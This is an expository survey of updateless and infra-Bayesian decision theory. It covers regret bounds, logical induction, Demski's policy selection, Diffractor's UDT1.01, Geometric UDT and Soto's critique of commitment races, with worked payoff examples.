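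In the program's version of Newcomb's problem, with $10 and $1 in the boxes, the 55% threshold for taking one box follows from the payoffs. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average payoff is then

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11),

so it should always take one box when α is above 0.55 and never when α is below 0.55. The program's success here confirms that it can evaluate policies correctly, but not that it can learn how a predictor behaves.

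### What low regret still allows

Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak". The regret bounds limit how far the agent falls short of what a hypothesis guarantees, so they don't answer this criticism. An agent can meet these bounds and still behave foolishly when the world follows a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes.

The following example is similar to his. A bad action gives the agent a loss of 1, a good action gives no loss, and a bad observation adds a loss of 3 whatever the agent does. All of the agent's hypotheses are infra-Bayesian bandits. Its policy is to take the bad action as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, and to take the good action forever once the pattern breaks. This policy has low regret under every hypothesis. Murphy could keep the pattern going only if he had nearly full control over the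 observations, and then he would rather make them all bad, for a loss of 3 per round, than alternate them, for an average loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. But if the observations simply happen to alternate in the agent's actual environment, it takes the bad action forever.

A broader set of hypotheses can rule out such policies without describing the whole pattern. Suppose the bad observations come exactly in the rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), which is about 61% of rounds. Suppose also that one hypothesis requires only that observations be good in rounds divisible by 4 or 9. Murphy can then make two thirds of the observations bad, giving the agent a loss of 2 per round. If the agent's policy is to take the bad action whenever it sees the square-free pattern, Murphy prefers to produce that pattern, because the agent's loss is then about 1.8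 + 1 = 2.8. The policy therefore has high regret, so a learner can't have it. Matolcsi considers this a real improvement on classical theory, but it remains unclear which hypotheses an agent would need for the real world.

Matolcsi also imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and then has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain. Since Murphy would never have allowed this, the agent's guarantees no longer apply, and it might touch the stove again. Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, which it must do to learn at all. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored the stove and been burned many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the agent's guarantee against touching the stove, though he allowed that this might be unavoidable. Kosoy granted that low regret doesn't rule out touching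 the stove. But she expected a natural learning algorithm to follow the best policy of some hypothesis that still looks plausible, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so.

Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement than low regret. She first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains best for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. She withdrew this proposal because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing a best policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way that touching it, or being an agent that would touch it, might help.

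## Agents that cannot write down a whole policy

Most of the results so far assume that someone can compare whole policies. The doctor who tests a patient each day and then treats or waits soon has too many policies to compare.

| Days | Strings of results | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 62 | About 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 2,046 | A number with 616 digits |
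| 30 | About 2.1 billion | A number with about 646 million digits |

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts by Diffractor, puts the number of policies for n steps at roughly |A| to the power |O|ⁿ, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| is the number of observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations per day, each extra day squares the number of policies and multiplies it by four. A table for one policy covering a year would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

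No search method can skip policies and still succeed in every environment. For any policy, we can imagine an environment that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it. A search that skips that policy will fail there, so a faster method has to rely on some assumption about the environment.

An agent can use a short program instead of a table that lists an action for every history. For example, the program "treat after a positive test" covers every string of results. But to find out which program is best, the agent has to calculate what each would lead to, and in doing so it learns things it didn't know at the start. It must then decide whether to be updateless about what it learned, too.

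### Uncertainty about calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about an unseen coin toss from uncertainty about an unfinished calculation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can settle the digit but not the coin toss. Standard probability theory requires B to be at least as likely as A whenever A implies B. Since every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, a perfect Bayesian is as sure of every digit of π as it is of 1 + 1 = 2.

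A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it while computing. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk by trading at these prices. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30¢ for ever larger n. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader could sell one share for each digit and make an average of 20¢ per share, so the total profit would grow without limit. For digits too distant to calculate, the price must therefore approach 10¢.

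A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. But it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider it impractical.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega can use a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950, as with the coin. An agent that calculates the digit, finds that it is even and conditions on this will refuse to pay. A logically updateless agent pays because it still counts the case in which the digit is odd, although that case is mathematically impossible.

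### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes that the agent choose a policy before it has finished thinking:

1. Run a logical inductor for a short time.
2. Use its probabilities to estimate the value of each policy on a limited list. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for much longer, give the results to the chosen program, and take the action it returns.

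The program can pay Omega regardless of what the longer run shows about the digit, and still use the longer run for everything else. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because if it held many policies that the inductor had barely assessed, the one with the highest estimate would probably be overrated.

An agent using this method pays Omega as long as the short run can't calculate the digit. It refuses to pay after getting the termite letter, and it takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem because it occasionally tries other policies.

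A harder test is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did before choosing. If the agent treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. With Demski's method, the predictor can repeat the short run and see which policy the agent chose. The agent therefore does best to choose a policy of taking one box, and it keeps to that policy after working out that the box is full. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both slightly less than 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff.

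The short run must also end before the agent knows too much about itself. Suppose a programmer runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it will plant the flowers. If it starts with axioms about itself, it may infer that it exists before choosing a policy and see no reason to plant.

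Demski thinks the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. He sketches a proof much like the one for the five-and-ten problem. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would be bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad, and it stops crossing, which a shorter first run delays but does not prevent.

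Demski also has no principle for deciding how long the first run should last. If it is too short, the inductor's probabilities are still erratic and the agent may choose a terrible policy. If it is too long, the inductor has already calculated the digit and the agent refuses to pay. The agent must choose its policy while it knows very little mathematics if it is to pay for an easy digit as well as a distant one. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack", and his results cover only its long-run behavior. One commenter suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one, but then someone has to choose the length of that run.

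### Observations that nobody planned for

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. The doctor's test results are plannable, but her estimate of how much a treatment helps, which she reaches after a long calculation, is usually unplanned. She could add every possible estimate to her table of instructions, but to choose well among these larger tables she would need further estimates, which would also be unplanned.

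An agent usually does better to wait for information it has not planned for, because its later choice can depend on that information. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives two exceptions. An opponent may be able to see a commitment the agent makes now but be unable to predict what the agent would do later. The agent may also expect its later estimates to be worse than its present ones.

In Diffractor's approach, the agent estimates how its overall expected utility would change if it took each action slightly more often in its present situation, and takes the action that would raise it most, rather than comparing whole policies. In one variant of Death in Damascus, an agent that goes to Aleppo with probability y earns 20y − 15y² on average. Raising y slightly increases this average only if y is below 2/3, so the agent goes to Aleppo when it expects to go there less than two thirds of the time,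 and to Damascus when it expects to go to Aleppo more often than that. If its expectations follow its behaviour, and Death can predict it no better than it can predict itself, it should end up near the best policy, y = 2/3.

An agent that improves its policy in small steps can also get stuck. In the earlier example, it keeps taking $10 after both heads and tails because changing only one choice would leave it with nothing.

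The agent then needs far less information. For the doctor's ten days, a full description of a policy-dependent environment takes more than 10⁶⁰⁰ numbers. About two million are enough if each action's influence on what happens in every other situation doesn't depend on what she does elsewhere. If she records only how each action affects her overall expected utility, she needs about two thousand. She might learn, for example, that being someone who keeps secrets generally raises her expected utility, without knowing which situations it improves.

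Rough estimates of what the other branches are worth thus replace the 2,036 unused instructions that the exact infra-Bayesian update required.

Since these estimates change as the agent learns, it needs a rule for which ones to use. It judges effects on its future by its present beliefs. For effects on other branches, such as Omega's payment on tails, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that didn't yet know how the coin would land. A later self would regard the coin as settled, and an earlier one would have preferred to leave the decision until it knew more. None of these effects is an absolute constraint, so an agent may break a promise if the stakes turn out much higher than it expected when it made the promise.

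Diffractor had hoped to get the estimates from a logical inductor but had not yet found a way. The method also depends on strong assumptions about how the agent's present estimates relate to its later ones.

### A mugging that never ends

If the agent judges effects on another branch by the beliefs it had before the branches split, later evidence can never end its obligations to that branch. In 2024, Demski illustrated this with a repeated mugging. Omega asks for $100 every week because the same distant digit of π is even, and would have given the reward every week if the digit had been odd. By the agent's prior, each payment is as good a bet as the first, so UDT recommends paying forever, even if the agent has calculated the digit many times.

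One reader saw nothing wrong with this. Demski's other example is harder to accept. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance to a world run by lizards, who will pay it $1,000,000 if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, while a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore refuses, even once it is certain that it lives on Earth. A learner needs a broad prior, which is likely to contain many such worlds.

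The same reader pointed out that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since they might give up apples for life in case a god rewards this after death. Demski replied that evidence can make a Bayesian stop believing in such a god, whereas an updateless agent keeps using the prior probability of the lizards.

### Letting the prior change

The LessWrong wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* covers proposals that let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a coauthor made the first of these proposals in 2023. Their agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it changes its mind about how to set priors. It then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. Seeing a coin land heads does not make the agent revise its prior, so it still pays Omega.

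Demski suggested another condition in 2024, without fully endorsing it. At any time, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. The agent can then pay Omega for a recent coin toss, but it eventually stops paying for an old one. But the agent is then no longer dynamically consistent, so it may want to bind itself before it updates. Demski answers that this inconsistency matters only if the agent trusts its present prior, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior has good reason not to.

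His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), starts from an AI that doesn't know whether people value rainbows or puppies. It considers both equally likely and will soon be able to tell which is true. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If people value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. The result depends on whether these values also apply to what the AI would have done in the other world.

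| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it, so UDT acts as if it had learned. If both worlds count, UDT always makes rainbows, even after the AI discovers that people value puppies.

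To prevent this, Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI falls back on what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy with the highest product of gains, where each gain is how much better the policy scores than the fallback under one hypothesis. When both worlds count, extra rainbows raise the score under one hypothesis exactly when they lower it under the other, so the AI has no reason to abandon the fallback, and it makes what people value.

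Whether such an agent pays Omega depends on how we divide its prior into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying in a single mugging loses $100 under "heads" with no gain in return, so the agent refuses. If Omega also offers the same game with heads and tails swapped, paying in both games gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays.

The method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. One commenter also rejected its motivation, arguing that if both worlds count equally whichever values are right, it makes sense to produce rainbows, which take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that equal odds may express doubt about our true values. In that case, always making rainbows would be an avoidable disaster if we actually value puppies.

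### Dependence on the prior

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, doubts that any such rule can remove the trade-off. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that an updateless agent never needs to fear information. But the agent must still use its prior to decide whether to let its actions depend on that information, so the quality of this decision depends on the quality of the prior.

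Suppose two agents are in a dispute. If one insists and the other gives way, they get 3 and 1. If both insist, each gets −10. An agent that waits to see what the other does can avoid the worst result, but an opponent who knows this will insist, leaving it with 1. If the agent instead commits itself at the start to insisting, and gives probability q to the other giving way, it expects

3q − 10(1 − q),

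which is above 1 when q is more than about 85%. If both agents start with q at 90%, both commit and each gets −10. Each followed the policy that was best by its own prior, and by committing before learning about the other, each lost the chance to correct its mistake.

Soto isn't convinced that more intelligent agents would avoid this. Making a Go program more capable helps it beat humans, but not copies of itself. Agents that become better at cooperating may also become better at exploiting each other.

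A commenter proposes that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. This rule never discourages clear thinking, and it preserves cooperation in many ordinary problems with predictors. The commenter accepts that such an agent would refuse to pay for a digit of π it had calculated, but suggests that it could commit beforehand if it expected many such offers. Soto replies that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be bad.
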